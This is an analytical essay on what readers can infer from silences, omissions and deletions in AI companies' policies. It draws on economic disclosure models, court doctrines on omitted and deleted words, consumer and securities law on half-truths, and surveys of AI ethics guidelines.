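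Suppose half of 1,000 sellers do not know their product's quality and so say nothing. The other 500 know theirs, with 100 at each quality from 1 to 5. If those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, there are 700 silent sellers with an average quality of 2.57. Informed sellers below that average do better by staying silent, and those above it do better by disclosing. Silence is then only twice as likely for a product of quality 1 or 2 as for a better one, a likelihood ratio of 2. If just 10% of sellers were uninformed, only informed sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and the average quality among silent sellers would fall to 1.71.

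*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. When the test shows low quality, the seller says nothing, and buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. An AI company that publishes no result for a test of dangerous capabilities may likewise have a bad result, an unclear one or none at all. Its silence about whether it is negotiating with an army would be hard to explain in the same way, because it would be expected to know.

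These models also leave out some reasons companies volunteer bad news. Smith points out that managers often do so, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid being sued for staying quiet. Anthropic's long explanation of why it had dropped its commitment to pause would be hard to understand if companies cared only about how each disclosure looked when they made it.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

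Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in the laboratory. In a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had revealed or withheld. The researchers also asked senders and receivers about their beliefs, including how senders expected receivers to act.

The unravelling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback, so senders were right to expect to benefit from withholding it.

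The example with five qualities shows how this can happen. If receivers act as though an undisclosed quality is 2.5, senders with a 1 or a 2 will withhold it, and the average undisclosed quality will be 1.5. Receivers will go on overestimating it by one point unless somebody shows them what those senders withheld.

People who read AI company policies seldom get such feedback. They may not learn what a company withheld until years later, if ever. But the experiment doesn't show that the public is too trusting about every omission, because its receivers knew that the sender had information and had chosen not to disclose it. Someone reading a policy often knows neither. A reader could easily be too trusting when a company refuses to answer a question and too suspicious when a policy just doesn't mention a topic.

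### An unanswered question and an unmentioned subject

Suppose a journalist asks an AI company whether it is negotiating to sell its models to an army, and a reader thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance that it is. The reader is 95% sure that the company knows the answer, 80% sure that it has a strong bias, and 95% sure that any bias is towards denial. With these invented numbers, Young and colleagues' model gives the following chances that the company is negotiating:

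| The company's response | 80% chance that pressure to be accurate is high | 20% chance that pressure is high |
|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 4% | 14% |
| Says nothing | 68% | 61% |

The pressure to be accurate matters more for a denial than for silence. A denial is strong evidence in a document that carries penalties for false statements but weak evidence in a casual remark, where a company with something to hide would probably say the same thing. Silence counts against the company in both settings but is much rarer in the casual one. A company that is negotiating would say nothing 62% of the time in the document (first column) but only 16% of the time in a casual remark (second column), mainly because there it would lie instead.

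This pressure varies widely among the documents that AI companies publish. It is high for a tax return that an executive signs under penalty of perjury, fairly high for a safety framework that California can enforce, and lower for a blog post about the company's principles. A reassuring sentence in such a post therefore deserves less weight than the same sentence in a framework, even before readers consider what either document leaves out.

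Now suppose nobody has asked, and the reader has only a usage policy that never mentions armies. If its writers never considered the subject, the policy would omit it whether or not the company was negotiating. Using the high-pressure figures, if there is a 50% chance that the writers thought they had to address military sales, the omission raises the reader's estimate that the company is negotiating from 20% to only 27%. If the chance is 10%, the estimate rises to 21%. Expertise and bias are the same as before, but the evidence has lost almost all its force because nobody asked the question.

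Some documents, such as California's statute, list subjects that a company is expected to address. A developer whose framework skips one of the statute's ten subjects has left something like a direct question unanswered, and readers can draw stronger conclusions from that than from its silence on a subject that no one had reason to raise.

A usage policy also differs from testimony because it consists mostly of rules. "Customers may not use our models for weapons" is neither a true nor a false report of what the company is doing. Unlike a seller who reveals a product's quality, a company that publishes such a rule gives up business it might want later, or at least has to explain itself if it changes its mind. A company with no military plans may therefore still decline to publish a ban. If it considered a ban and rejected it, the reader can reasonably infer that it valued the flexibility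 more than the goodwill the ban would have earned. That supports the claim that the company wanted to keep an option open, but it is much weaker evidence that the company had a plan to use it.

A refusal to answer a journalist's specific question is stronger evidence than a gap in a published policy. If someone at the company read the question, the company has considered the subject. Answering yes or no takes up no space in a policy and, if the question is about a present fact, doesn't commit the company to anything in future. The journalist also chose the subject before the company refused to answer, so nobody can have picked it afterwards from many possible gaps. And an innocent company can usually end the suspicion with one sentence, which makes unravelling plausible.

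Young and colleagues suggest that "no comment", changing the subject and similar evasions should usually count as silence. They make an exception for a source with a genuine reason not to speak, such as ongoing legal proceedings. Trade secrets can be another reason. Smith cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, locations or times when asked on conference calls. The researchers attribute this to commercially sensitive information. A company that will not disclose the price of a military contract may have the same motive. This explanation is less convincing if the question is only whether a contract exists, unless the customer has demanded secrecy.

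A company can also make its refusals uninformative by never commenting on customers. If it gives the same reply whether or not a contract exists, the likelihood ratio is 1. This works only if the company is consistent. If it readily denies false rumours about contracts but says "we don't comment on customers" about the rest, its audience can tell which rumours are true.

Journalists can often test for this by asking several questions at once. If a company ignores the whole email, it may have missed the deadline or have a press office that rarely replies. If it answers four questions and skips the fifth, those explanations become much less likely. Asking competitors the same question helps too, because a flat "no" from most of them suggests that a company with nothing to hide can answer at little risk. The test works better when the question leaves few innocent reasons not to answer. "Are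 you negotiating with any military?" has a definite answer today, whereas an executive might decline to answer "Will you ever work with the military?" because nobody at the company knows.

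## How the law reads omitted and deleted words

A judge cannot ask a legislature why it left a phrase out of a statute but still has to decide the case, so courts have developed presumptions about what missing words mean. Each presumption depends on an assumption about how drafters work, and an assumption that is reasonable for Congress may not be reasonable for a team editing a company's web page.

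### Lists that leave something out

The best-known of these presumptions is *expressio unius*, short for a Latin maxim meaning that to express one thing is to exclude others. Under this rule, a hotel sign that reads "Dogs and cats welcome" would be read as excluding goats. The rule assumes that whoever wrote the sign considered pets in general and chose which ones to allow.

American courts drop the presumption when that assumption looks doubtful. In *Chevron U.S.A. v. Echazabal* (2002), an oil company turned away a man with a liver condition because work at its refinery might make him worse. Disability law let employers reject workers who would endanger other people in the workplace. The US Supreme Court disagreed with the man's argument that Congress, by mentioning only other people, had barred employers from rejecting someone for his own safety. The statute introduced this defence with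 "may include", which suggests an example, and nothing else persuaded the Court that Congress had left out danger to the worker on purpose.

A usage policy's list of banned uses is often a set of examples too. A company may add items as abuses are discovered, and put a general ban in front to cover the rest. American courts usually read "including" as introducing examples, whereas Zhu's codebook treats an "including" list as defining the scope of a commitment. Under the courts' reading, deleting one item could leave the general ban as wide as before. The presumption works better for a list of exceptions. If a policy exempts "medical and academic research" from a ban, readers can fairly infer that the company did not mean to exempt market research, because an open-ended exception would defeat the rule.

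### Words in one section and missing from the next

A related presumption comes from a case about a Florida arson ring that burned at least eighteen buildings for the insurance. Joseph Russello owned one of them and collected $340,043.09. After a jury convicted him under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, the government claimed the money. One subsection made racketeers forfeit "any interest" they had acquired through the crime, while the next covered only interests in the criminal enterprise. Russello argued that the first had the same limit, and that insurance money was not an interest in an enterprise.

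In *Russello v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously declined to attribute a difference in wording between two parts of a statute to a drafting mistake. When Congress includes particular language in one section of an Act and omits it from another, courts generally presume that it did so "intentionally and purposely". The Court later applied this presumption in *Bates v. United States*, which concerned the misuse of student-aid funds. One subsection of the statute required an "intent to defraud" and another, enacted at the same time, did not mention it, so prosecutors using the second did not have to prove that intent.

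Russello also pointed to a drug statute from the same Congress and month, which expressly made offenders forfeit "profits". The Court replied that the language of one statute is usually little help in interpreting different language in another. It also declined to rely on bills that members of Congress had introduced years later, because a later Congress's views are weak evidence of what an earlier one intended.

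The presumption can fail even within one statute. Federal law largely stops states and cities from regulating trucking, but it makes an exception for the safety authority of a "State". Almost every other provision in that section mentions states together with their political subdivisions. Towing companies in Columbus, Ohio, argued that Congress had therefore deliberately left cities out of the exception. In *Columbus v. Ours Garage & Wrecker Service, Inc.* (2002), the Supreme Court admitted that this contrast made the case closer than an earlier one. But it read the exceptions together and in context, and did not find the clear sign it required that Congress meant to exclude cities.

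Courts that apply the presumption assume that the same people wrote both sections carefully and compared them. The presumption is also practical, because once courts apply a rule consistently, drafters can learn that courts will treat an omission as meaningful and write accordingly. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2014) quotes the Supreme Court's wish that Congress should "legislate against a background of clear interpretive rules".

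Nobody has given the editors of company web pages a similar warning. The assumption that differences in wording are deliberate is more plausible for a safety framework that lawyers have reviewed because California can enforce it. If such a framework promises outside testing for biological risks but only "testing" for cyber risks, the difference is probably deliberate, as long as one team wrote both passages at about the same time. Comparisons between companies are much weaker evidence of intent. If the Court would not use another statute from the same month to interpret RICO, a reader should be wary of using Anthropic's wording to interpret OpenAI's silence. Such a comparison can show that OpenAI's policy lacks something, but it provides little evidence of why.

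### Language that a legislature discarded

The history of the RICO bill also counted against Russello. An early version had a single forfeiture provision, limited to "all interest in the enterprise". Congress later split it in two and dropped "in the enterprise" from the first part. The Court presumed that Congress had not wanted the limit there.

A similar argument helped a Nicaraguan woman who had overstayed her visa and feared persecution at home because of her brother's politics. American law offered her two kinds of protection. The government could not deport her if she would more likely than not face persecution, and it could choose to grant her asylum if she had a "well-founded fear" of it. Immigration officials argued that both tests required a probability above 50%. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), held that the tests differed. It cited a scholar's example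 of a country where the authorities kill every tenth man or send him to a labour camp, so that anyone who escaped would have a well-founded fear of going back.

The Senate's bill would have restricted asylum to refugees who also met the stricter test. The House's bill did not, and Congress enacted the House's version on this point. The Court refused to read the restriction back into the law, on the principle that Congress does not silently enact language "that it has earlier discarded in favor of other language". The Court was quoting a dissent from an earlier case, and it used the bill's history only to confirm what it had already concluded from the text.

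The assumption is that the legislature had both versions in front of it and chose between them. In *Cardoza-Fonseca*, records supported this, including years of testimony in which officials objected to the "well-founded fear" wording. Someone who rewrites a company's policy normally has the old text too, so the assumption fits deletions better than most other omissions. But companies rarely publish anything like committee reports, and the executive who approves a new policy may never have compared it with the old one.

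A company's old policy also differs from a rejected bill in that it was in force, so the closer legal comparison is an amendment. In *Stone v. INS* (1995), the Supreme Court presumed that Congress intends its amendments to have a real effect. A reader who applied that presumption could conclude that a company that cut its military ban no longer prohibits military use as such. The policy could now allow that use even if the company had no plans for it. Similarly, the missing words "in the enterprise" helped show that RICO reached insurance money, whether or not Congress had planned to seize any.

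### Words struck out of a contract

Parties to a contract under English commercial law sometimes cross out a clause in a standard printed form before signing it, leaving the deletion visible. If they later disagree about what the remaining words mean, one party may point to the crossed-out clause as proof of what they intended.

Conroy (2019) explains in *Deleted Terms in Construction Contracts* that English judges have disagreed about whether to consider words deleted from a contract. In one line of cases, judges treat the deleted words as if they had never been there, because the parties took them out of the agreement. In another, judges treat them as part of the background and may use them to resolve an ambiguity in the words that remain.

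Mr Justice Christopher Clarke reviewed both lines in *Mopani Copper Mines v Millennium Underwriting* (2008). The parties disputed whether a mining company's insurance covered only construction risks at its new copper smelting facilities in Zambia or operational risks as well, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Interpretation of wording*. They had deleted cover for operational risks from one of the conditions, according to a case summary by the barristers' chambers 7KBW, *Mopani Copper Mines Plc –v- Millennium Underwriting Ltd* (2008). The judge decided for the claimant without relying on the deleted words, so his guidance on them did not bind later courts, though they have followed it.

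His general rule was that deleted words cannot help to interpret a contract. He allowed two exceptions. Words deleted from a printed form may resolve an ambiguity in neighbouring paragraphs, and if the remaining words are ambiguous, a deletion may show what the parties did not agree to. He added that even then, judges should be careful about what they infer. The parties may have thought the deleted words added nothing or conflicted with another clause, kept only the words both sides could accept, or made a mistake.

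The Court of Appeal relied on the second exception to decide *Narandas-Girdhar v Bradstock* (2016). A debtor had proposed an arrangement with his creditors that would take effect only if his wife's creditors accepted a similar one. A modification deleted that condition, and his wife's creditors then rejected her proposal. After he became bankrupt, the debtor argued that his arrangement had still depended on hers. The court found the remaining words ambiguous, looked at the deletion and ruled against him. The deleted words were unusually good evidence because they had dealt with the exact question in dispute.

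A shipping case from August 2026 went the other way. A ship carrying wheat to Nigeria could not get a berth at Warri, and its owners ordered it back to Lagos because of the risk of pirates. The parties had deleted two sub-clauses of a standard piracy clause, including one that expressly let a ship leave a dangerous area. The charterer argued that the owners had given up that right by agreeing to the deletion, and that no hire was due for the roughly three days the ship was away. But the owners could still rely on a third sub-clause, which allowed "reasonable preventative measures". The judge found this wording clear and so ignored the deletion, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood reports in *The Grande Island*. He added that the rights were independent, so deleting one did not narrow the other. Another law firm, Hill Dickinson, notes in *Court considers relevance of deleted words in construing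 a standard form charterparty* (2026) that a separate war-risks clause in the same contract also covered piracy and gave the owners much the same protection. Anyone who had compared only the two versions of the piracy clause would have got the owners' rights wrong.

The law firm Mills & Reeve gives the lawyers' view that parties delete words from a contract for many reasons other than wanting the opposite of what the words said. The magazine Building expressed the ordinary reader's view, that the parties did want the opposite, when it asked "Why else delete the words?" about a construction contract from which the parties had cut a requirement that the employer give notice before deducting damages.

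Some English judges look at deleted words in a contract. Conroy quotes a leading textbook, which argues that the deletion is physically part of the signed contract, so both parties had it in front of them. That reason applies poorly to web pages, which usually show only the current text. Someone who finds an old version in an archive is more like the borrower in *Bou-Simon v BGC Brokers* (2018), who relied on clauses that the parties had cut from an earlier draft of a loan agreement. The Court of Appeal decided the case without the deleted clauses, and one judge thought such clauses would seldom be relevant to whether a court should read an unwritten term into a contract. The comparison isn't exact, because a draft is only a proposal, while a company's old policy was once its public position. But a company also writes its policy alone, so a deletion can't show what two parties agreed.

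### Silence and half-truths

Investors and consumers sometimes sue over omissions that they say deceived them. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when silence can count as securities fraud. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

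An investor, Moab Partners, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits false statements about material facts and the omission of material facts needed to keep a company's existing statements from being misleading. Moab argued that a separate regulation, Item 303, had required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its income.

The Court held unanimously that breaking such a duty is not enough. The rule covers half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out a critical qualification, and excludes pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give that silence no particular meaning. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake (a pure omission) with one who tells them he had dessert (a half-truth). Its other example of a half-truth was a seller who tells a buyer about two possible new roads near a property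 but doesn't mention a third that might cut through it.

Moab and the US government reasonably replied that investors know Item 303 requires companies to report such trends, so they will take silence to mean that there are none. The Court rejected this argument because Rule 10b-5(b) refers to "statements made", and because treating every missing item as a half-truth would make section 11(a) of the Securities Act redundant. That section expressly makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. The Court called the lack of similar words in Rule 10b-5(b) "telling", so its ruling that silence is not fraud relied partly on what the rule leaves out.

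A pure omission can therefore be good evidence without being securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still penalise a company that ignores Item 303, and California can enforce its requirement that developers justify changes to their safety frameworks even if nobody was misled.

Consumer law uses a similar test, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out in a 1983 policy statement on deception. A claim, omission or other act by a company is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product. The FTC looks at the impression the whole message creates and does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

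In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered tractors that could spray hot fuel when someone loosened the cap, a danger the manufacturer had not adequately warned owners about. The FTC found the inadequate warning unfair to owners but not deceptive. It reasoned that consumers may hold mistaken beliefs about almost anything, and no seller can correct them all. It also said that pure omissions do not generally reflect a deliberate act by the seller, so even a consumer protection agency declined to presume intent from silence.

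Suppose an AI company writes, "Our usage policy bars customers from using our models to choose targets for weapons." The policy does contain that ban, but armies sign separate contracts that override it. The sentence is true, yet most readers would wrongly conclude that no army uses the models to choose targets. Adding "unless a separate agreement allows it" would correct that impression. If the company had published nothing on the subject, some readers might have guessed the same thing, but not because of anything the company said.

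Whether the short version would break the law depends on who relied on it. The FTC would have to show that the missing exception was likely to matter to consumers, for example because some of them refuse to buy from military suppliers. An investor suing for fraud would have to show that the exception mattered to investors. The Supreme Court in *Macquarie* did not say exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth.

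The same distinction gives companies a reason to delete a ban. A ban with undisclosed exceptions may be a half-truth, while a policy that never mentions the subject is usually a pure omission. A careful lawyer who learns of the exceptions will advise the company to publish them or cut the ban. A deletion made on that advice is evidence that exceptions existed or were planned, so legal advice is not always an innocent explanation. The company also stopped making a misleading statement, which counts in its favour on the question of concealment, at least if it announced the change.

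### When the law has to establish intent

The presumptions about statutes and contracts constantly refer to intent, but they do not establish what any person was thinking. Hundreds of legislators vote on a bill for different reasons, and courts still have to give its words one meaning. English judges interpreting a contract ask what a reasonable reader would understand it to mean and mostly disregard the parties' private thoughts.

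Some claims do depend on a person's state of mind. An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove that the defendant meant to deceive, though most courts also accept proof of recklessness. Lawyers rarely try to prove this from a published document alone. They use the court's power to make the other side hand over emails, drafts and meeting notes, and they question witnesses under oath.

For a deleted military ban, useful records would include the draft in which the ban first disappeared, the comments beside it, and any messages between the policy team and the people selling to governments. An email asking to remove the ban before a meeting with an army would be strong evidence of a plan, while a comment reading "duplicates section 2" would suggest routine editing. The dates also matter, because negotiations that began a year after the deletion cannot have prompted it. Even when investigators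 can compel disclosure, companies can usually withhold confidential legal advice, so if a lawyer recommended the deletion, investigators may never see the document that explains it.

The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony before it accuses a company of anything, and it can ask a federal court to enforce those demands. In mid-October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It had begun the investigation that summer, and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify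 in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could find a violation without deciding what anyone intended. The known subjects of its investigation so far do not include why either company deleted anything from its policies, although files about safeguards could contain drafts that explain the deletions. The FTC generally keeps material it obtains this way confidential during an investigation, so outsiders may see little of it unless the agency brings a case.

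## What surveys of ethics guidelines found missing

Researchers who cannot demand a company's drafts and emails have to work from what it publishes. From about 2019, several groups of academics collected AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and research institutes, and counted the subjects in them. These counts also show omissions, since a principle that appears in 6 of 84 documents is missing from the other 78. But how much the researchers find missing depends heavily on choices they make before they start counting.

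### How to code an absence

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) built their list of subjects from the guidelines themselves. One researcher tagged every relevant passage in 84 guidelines, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these into categories and ended up with eleven principles. This method can show that a subject is rare, but it can't discover a subject that all the guidelines omit, because such a subject produces no tags.

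A list from outside the documents avoids that problem but relies on someone's judgement of what the documents should contain. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, used both approaches. He tabulated 22 issues that each appeared in at least two of the 22 guidelines he reviewed, then wrote about other subjects he thought the guidelines had neglected.

Next, the coders have to decide what counts as one text. Jobin and colleagues counted documents, and their corpus includes two each from IBM, Intel and Microsoft. One of Intel's is a white paper on privacy. If it doesn't cover jobs but Intel's other paper does, the count includes an omission even though the company has addressed the subject. Something similar happened with the World Economic Forum, which Jobin and colleagues say published a report on using AI to help the environment but left the point out of its AI guidelines. The only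 Forum document in their corpus is a white paper on preventing discrimination in machine learning, which few readers would expect to discuss ecosystems.

A subject can look common or rare depending on which words a survey counts as synonyms for it. Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in 6 of 84 documents (7%), while Hagendorff found it in 11 of 22 (50%), although their collections overlapped. The main reason is probably that Hagendorff put "inclusion" in the same category as solidarity, whereas Jobin and colleagues put it under justice and fairness, along with more than a dozen other terms such as equity, redress and accessibility. Their category for dignity contained only the word "dignity".

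Coders also need a threshold for how much text counts as a mention. Hagendorff ticked a box only if a guideline discussed the issue in at least one paragraph, but he made an exception for guidelines so short that they contain only brief mentions. He could therefore tick a box for a single word in Microsoft's 75-word list of principles, but not for a full sentence in the 108,092-word guideline from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The exception is reasonable, since Microsoft would otherwise have scored zero, but it means a tick represents different amounts of attention in different documents.

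Software makes it practical to search much larger collections. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) started with 730 documents cited in earlier surveys and inventories. It kept the 436 that made recommendations about AI ethics and could be obtained in a final English version, then searched them for Jobin and colleagues' keywords. The table restates both sets of results as omissions.

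| Theme | Missing from Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents | Missing from Gornet and colleagues' 436 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13% | 41% |
| Justice and fairness | 19% | 82% |
| Privacy | 44% | 76% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 60% | 94% |
| Trust | 67% | 36% |
| Sustainability | 83% | 64% |
| Dignity | 85% | 72% |
| Solidarity | 93% | 93% |

The two columns agree on solidarity and on little else. Some of the differences may be real, because Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting in April 2019 and organisations have since taken up new subjects. But that can hardly explain why justice and fairness went from one of the most common themes to one of the rarest. Gornet and colleagues found "fair" or "fairness" in 72% of their 436 documents. They found the word "privacy" in 305, but their privacy theme includes only 106, presumably because the filter for themes was stricter than a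 search for one word. The number of documents that leave out privacy is therefore 131 by the word search and 330 by the theme count.

### Huckin's five kinds of silence

A count of omissions doesn't show whether a writer hid something or had no reason to mention it. Huckin (2002), in *Textual silence and the discourse of homelessness*, describes five kinds of silence. A speech-act silence is itself a message, like a pointed refusal to reply. A presuppositional silence leaves out what the writer assumes readers already know, and a discreet one protects a confidence or somebody's feelings. In a genre-based silence, the conventions for that type of document exclude the subject. Huckin calls a silence manipulative only when the writer intentionally conceals something.

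He studied American newspaper coverage of homelessness from 1999. His method is to compare texts on the same subject to find the range of topics a writer could have raised, then check what each text leaves out. If most articles on homelessness discussed the cost of housing, for example, an article that omitted it would stand out. Surveys of AI guidelines use the same baseline when they compare documents with one another.

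The comparison shows that something is missing, but to show that the omission was intentional, Huckin looks outside the text. He calls manipulative silence the hardest type to identify, because the analyst "has fewer formal cues to work with" and must pay more attention to political, cultural and rhetorical circumstances (quoted in Eubanks, *Rugged Truth*, 2021). In practice, the analyst has to ask what the writer knew, who gained from the omission, and whether readers could have found the information elsewhere.

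Circumstances like these can show that a writer had a motive and an opportunity, but a sincere writer may have had both. Eubanks compares how two Chicago newspapers wrote about individualism in the 1920s and 1930s. The *Defender* reported harms to marginalised people that the *Tribune*, which praised individualism, left out, and she concludes that the *Tribune*'s silences were manipulative. The contrast is good evidence that a Chicago newspaper could have reported those harms, but weaker evidence that the *Tribune*'s editors meant to deceive anyone, because they may have believed what they printed. A later chapter, *Propaganda by Omission* (2019), examines American discussion of North Korea and attributes selective coverage to ideology and national myths. People who share an ideology can leave out the same facts without planning to. The chapter also adds caveats about what an analyst can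 claim about an author's intent.

Huckin's definition of genre-based silence also makes it hard to call an omission manipulative. He writes that the author "may be aware of the omission" and still not be using it to manipulate anyone. Evidence that a company knew its principles didn't mention military customers would therefore not be enough to show manipulation.

But an omission that follows convention can still matter. *Hearing Silence* (2015), a study of American résumés and cover letters, examines how researchers can tell meaningful exclusions from those that merely follow the genre. Few people would object that tax forms lack drawings, but some résumé conventions may put certain groups of applicants at a disadvantage, and people who already write successful résumés are unlikely to notice. The article recommends asking the people whom the convention excludes. It also notes that omissions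 are hard to trace without records of what the writers removed, such as minutes or correspondence. Companies that write AI principles helped create the convention that such documents should be short and general, so citing convention explains an omission but doesn't settle whether the convention suited the companies.

### What the early surveys found

Almost all the guidelines in these surveys date from before 2020. Few came from the companies that now lead the field, and none was the kind of safety framework that developers began publishing in 2023. The surveys are now useful mainly for their methods and as a record of what people writing about AI ethics at the time thought worth mentioning.

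Jobin and colleagues found no principle that appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in the most (73), followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence and responsibility (60 each) and privacy (47). Sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6) appeared in the fewest. Jobin and colleagues identify gaps by comparing the guidelines with one another, and they suggest that sustainability and solidarity may be "flying under the radar" of the mainstream discussion, which attributes the gaps to inattention. For sustainability they also apply an outside standard, calling its rarity particularly problematic because AI uses so much energy.

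Hagendorff went further in saying what ought to be there. Among his complaints:

- Hardly any guideline discusses political abuse, such as automated propaganda, deepfakes and election fraud.
- Only two explicitly address democratic control of AI.
- Virtually none deals with hidden costs, such as electronic waste, energy use and the low-paid workers who label data.
- None raises the issue of industry funding for AI research.

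He warns that his own sampling created some of the gaps. For instance, he excluded guidelines about robots, so robot ethics was bound to be rare. He sees no good reason for some omissions, such as political abuse, but considers it justified to leave out machine consciousness and AGI, which he calls purely speculative. Few readers would now excuse a leading developer's silence about AGI on that ground, so what counts as a justified omission can change within a few years.

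He mostly explains the omissions by who wrote the guidelines. He suggests that they leave out AGI because most of the authors were computer scientists rather than philosophers. But AGI is the main subject of OpenAI's Charter, one of his 22 documents, so the omission was less complete than he says. He also notes that engineers can address the most common issues, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, with technical tools. He connects this with a male-dominated way of thinking about ethics, which favours calculation over care. Women made up 41.7% of the named authors, or 31.3% if the AI Now Institute's reports are excluded. AI Now is a research group led by women, and its reports paid more attention to social and ecological context. However, this link between authorship and content is a correlation among a few documents, and AI Now differed from the other authors in many other ways.

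*The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, De los Ríos and Walters, 2022) found a different gap in the 47 guidelines it reviewed. Most applied fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency to the decisions that algorithms make, but relatively few applied them to the business decisions of the companies behind the algorithms. A guideline might require explanations for a lending algorithm's refusals without requiring the lender to explain why it bought the algorithm. A keyword search would miss this gap because the guideline would still contain the word "transparency". Attard-Frost and colleagues judge the guidelines by the guidelines' own values, which they think should apply to companies as well as to their software.

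Gornet and colleagues used software to group words that occur together in the documents, then looked for topics missing from the groups. The main groups were about technology, regulation and business. They found no group about the people who use AI, and little strong discussion of social justice at the level of these groups, although researchers have documented sexism, racism and labour inequality in AI. They concede that the method suits common themes better than rare ones. For example, some documents discuss struggles over power, but the software discarded these discussions as statistically marginal. The method can therefore help locate possible omissions, but someone has to read the documents to confirm them.

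In *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines*, Franzke (2022) judged 70 documents by a philosopher's standard and found that they do not adequately define "ethics".

These surveys support one another less than their number suggests, because they cover many of the same documents. According to Gornet and colleagues, 18 of the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed were also in Jobin and colleagues' corpus. Gornet and colleagues' own corpus shares 73 documents with Jobin and colleagues' and 35 with Attard-Frost and colleagues'. If all the surveys find that a subject is rare, they may be counting its absence from the same few dozen documents several times.

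### What a count of mentions measures

Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, object to treating the most frequent principles as the most important. A principle may be rare because organisations disagree about it or because it is hard to turn into a rule, and it may still matter a great deal. They quote the researchers behind another survey, who were often asked why sustainability did not feature more prominently. These researchers cared about the environment, but too few documents discussed it for them to call it a theme.

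Of the 22 guidelines in Hagendorff's table, 18 discuss privacy and 8 discuss military uses or an AI arms race. This difference doesn't show that their writers thought privacy was more than twice as important. Because 14 of the 22 left out military matters, the omission was normal at the time, so finding it in a company's principles in 2019 was very weak evidence that the company planned to sell to armies.

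How often guidelines mention a principle is no better as a measure of intent, because organisations can mention a principle without acting on it. Hagendorff cites an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to scenarios involving ethical problems at work. Some had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, and some had not. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario. If seeing a principle makes so little difference to people's decisions, its absence probably predicts little about them either. The result may not apply to a usage policy, which a company can enforce by closing a customer's account.

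### Companies compared with public bodies and experts

If companies omit a subject much more often than other organisations do, that is better evidence that their interests played a part than if everyone omits it. Rudschies and colleagues provide the figures for such a test. They coded 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019, of which 14 came from public bodies, 14 from expert groups and 12 from the private sector. Converted into omissions, some of their results are:

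| Principle | Public bodies that omit it (of 14) | Expert groups that omit it (of 14) | Companies that omit it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Explainability | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Sustainability | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Contestability | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Freedom | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Dignity | 8 | 7 | 12 |

All twelve companies leave out both freedom and dignity. The omission of freedom is more informative, because most public bodies mention freedom, while more than half of them also leave out dignity. Rudschies and colleagues conclude that companies prefer principles for which technical solutions or laws already exist. They suspect that companies are reluctant to accept further restraints because doing so would conflict with their interests.

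Companies may omit more issues of every kind simply because they write less. Hagendorff's figures seem to support this. The industry guidelines he reviewed cover 9.1 issues on average, compared with 10.8 for those from science. The industry group includes two long guidelines from the IEEE, which cover 14 and 18 issues. Without them, the industry average falls to 6.8, so the gap between companies and scientists is larger than he reports.

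Length does not fully explain how many issues a document covers. The principles of Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and IBM cover six issues each, though they range from 75 to 4,488 words. The Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, cover twelve in 646 words, and the Beijing AI Principles cover thirteen in 766. An academic group concerned with fair algorithms covered only five in 1,359 words, because its subject was narrow. With so few short documents to compare, one can conclude only that a company with room for 800 words could have covered more than six issues if it had wanted to.

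The pattern in Rudschies and colleagues' data also looks too uneven for brevity alone to explain. Of the fifteen principles for which they give figures by sector, public bodies' guidelines mention 73% on average and companies' guidelines mention 42%. If the companies had cut everything in proportion, freedom would still appear in about five of their twelve guidelines. None of the twelve mention it, while ten mention privacy.

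Some of this comes from how Rudschies and colleagues coded the documents. Five of the 12 companies mention human rights in general, which include freedom and dignity. If those mentions counted as covering freedom, the number of companies covering it would rise from zero to five. That would still be a much smaller share than among the public bodies, where at least 11 of 14 would cover it.

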